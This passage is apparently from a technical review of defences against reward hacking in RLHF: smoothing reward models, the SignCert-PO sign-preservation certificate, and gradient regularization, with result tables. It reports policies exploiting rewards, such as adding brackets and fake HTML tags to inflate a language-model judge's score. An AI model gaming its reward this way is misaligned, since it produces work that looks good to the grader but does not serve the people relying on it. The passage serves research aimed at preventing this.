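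The study also reports that an attack on full documents raised a document's rank in 40% of cases on certified lists, compared with 97% without a defence. This is consistent with the certificate, because a document can rise without entering the top ten. But the 40% figure is a weak estimate because it comes from only six queries (3% of 200).

### The cost over a training run

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which eight GPUs each process 32 answers per step for 2,000 steps, or 512,000 answers in total. Ordinary training calls the reward model once per answer. Scoring 1,000 masked copies of each answer would take 512 million calls, and scoring a million copies, the number Chen and colleagues used per request, would take 512 billion.

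Even with a thousand copies, the estimate would still be rough. CertDR used that many and had to allow for a sampling error of 0.086 in the gap between two scores. On a reward range of 25 points, the same error would be about 2 points, before any allowance for edits. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

Training against the smoothed reward needn't take this many calls, however. The bound on the clipped average holds for every text without any sampling. Sampling is needed only to estimate the smoothed reward of a particular answer, and a noisy estimate is enough for training. If the reward model scores one randomly masked copy of each answer, the result is correct on average. Dr.GRPO's update is proportional to the rewards, so its average direction is the same as with exact smoothed rewards. A developer could therefore optimize a reward with a proven Lipschitz constant without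 making extra calls to the reward model, though the noise would slow learning. This doesn't work for the median, or for the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation.

A reward model with a built-in bound, like the small classifiers of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, wouldn't need sampling. It also wouldn't need clipping, because such a bound doesn't depend on the range of the output. However, their method doesn't cover transformers.

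Accuracy is the harder problem with smoothing. At β = 0.9, the reward model receives about five tokens of a 53-token summary, which is hardly enough to judge whether the summary is faithful.

### Certifying against changes to the reward model

Ono and colleagues certify a different property. They start from the advantage of an answer, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

A_j = r(x, y_j) − average of r over the K answers in the group

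Training makes answer j more likely if A_j is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign.

The final layer computes the reward as w · h_j + b, where h_j is the answer's last hidden state. The constant b cancels when one subtracts the group average. If h̄ is the average hidden state of the group, adding a vector δ to the weights w changes the advantage by δ · (h_j − h̄). The most damaging δ of a given length points along h_j − h̄, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

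Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The certified sign-preservation radius is the absolute value of an answer's advantage divided by the answer's distance from the group average. For example, an answer with an advantage of 1.2 at a distance of 4 has a radius of 0.3. An answer with an advantage of 3 at a distance of 30 has a radius of 0.1, so its sign is less secure despite the larger advantage. Since A_j equals w · (h_j − h̄), the radius is also the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h_j − h̄, so for a given w it depends only on the direction in which the answer differs from the group average.

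The training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by

1 − ε / Δ_j

With ε = 0.15, the two answers get weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and their advantages become 0.6 and −1.5. The method reverses the update for any answer whose radius is below ε. An answer with a fragile negative advantage therefore becomes more likely, which doesn't seem clearly beneficial. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of the radii in each batch, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, falls below it. It doesn't base ε on an estimate of the reward model's error.

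To test the method, Ono and colleagues used a stronger "gold" model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the pairs of answers used to train a smaller reward model, and later judged the trained policies. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The "best alternative" is the best of three other methods for countering reward hacking.

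| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Best alternative | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

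SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though some leads were smaller than the variation between runs. It took no longer per step than Dr.GRPO. Much of its largest gain came from avoiding a late collapse. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, and SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at the right moment would have reduced the gap from 39 points to about 6. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because both methods collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

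The certificate doesn't limit how much a token edit can change the reward, because the edit changes h_j rather than w, and the method doesn't bound changes in h_j. In the closest experiment, which added slight random noise to the token embeddings, answers with larger radii kept their signs more often (rank correlation 0.67). The noise was random and very different from a real token substitution, so the result is weak evidence about deliberately chosen edits.

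An appendix gives a second radius, |A_j| / ‖w‖, for changes to the hidden states. This could become a certificate for token edits if one proved a limit on how far an edit can move the hidden state, but that again requires a useful Lipschitz bound for the transformer. The guarantee is narrow even for changes to the reward model, because it treats the earlier layers as fixed. Ono and colleagues prove that the approximate radius for changes to all the weights is never larger than the radius with those layers fixed, and may be smaller.

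### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model unchanged and try to keep the policy where its scores vary gently. Training maximizes

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once after a small step along the gradient. It reuses the same answers for both, so an update takes 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while writing the answers takes over seven seconds.

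The theory connects flatness with accuracy in two steps, and both rely on strong assumptions. The first step assumes that the policy's outputs are numeric vectors with Gaussian noise, and that the slope of the reward changes at a limited rate as the output changes. Under these assumptions, if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the average reward, the policy seldom produces "sharp" pairs, meaning two outputs within a distance δ whose rewards differ by more than a score gap K.

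The second step assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L. Two outputs within δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ, so a sharp pair with K > Lδ must involve an error. If sharp pairs have probability P, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this is about 0.013. The inequality shows that sharp pairs imply a loss. Removing them does not guarantee that the reward model is accurate, because a model that gives every input the same score also has no sharp pairs.

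Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't carry over directly to text, where a suitable distance is hard to define. They also acknowledge that the method could favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong, though they didn't observe this and knew of no reward with such regions. *Reward Under Attack* found a wide plateau around optimized tokens, which suggests that such regions exist, although this plateau is over texts rather than a policy's weights.

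The next table shows their results with Qwen2.5 policies. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
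| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The gains were largest with the language-model judge, which was easy to exploit. Without a penalty, the policy learned to raise its score by adding brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. In a separate run on TL;DR, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell together. This supports the link between flatness and accuracy in practice, but the experiments didn't measure how rewards respond to token edits. Such training changes only the policy, so the reward model's worst-case change, ω(x, d), stays the same.

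### Whether a local guarantee reaches the policy

A certificate that covers only a few edits to the starting model's answers would soon be irrelevant during training, because the policy moves much further than that. In Ono and colleagues' TL;DR runs with Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO reached its best true reward at a KL divergence of about 100. If this is the usual total over an answer in natural logarithms, a typical answer had become about 10^43 times as likely as under the starting model. Even without training, two summaries of the same post could easily differ in 40 of their 53 tokens. With β = 0.9, the smoothed reward can change by up to 99% of its range over 40 substitutions, so the bound gives almost no information about how the two summaries compare.

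Certifying the policy's current answers during training would be more relevant. It could show whether an answer's advantage depends on a few particular tokens, and the developer could give less weight to answers where it does. It would not detect an error that survives small edits. For example, it would miss the introductory sentence that earned a perfect score from the Qwen process reward model if slightly edited versions of that sentence score equally well.

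Training on the smoothed reward applies the bound everywhere, but this may not change what the policy learns. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from individual tokens, masking 90% of the tokens multiplies every contribution to the smoothed reward by 0.1, deserved or not, and the ranking of answers stays the same. Smoothing suppresses errors that depend on several tokens together. A flaw that adds reward only when ten particular tokens are all visible affects one masked copy in ten billion. But smoothing also suppresses credit for a reasoning step that takes ten tokens to read, by the same amount.
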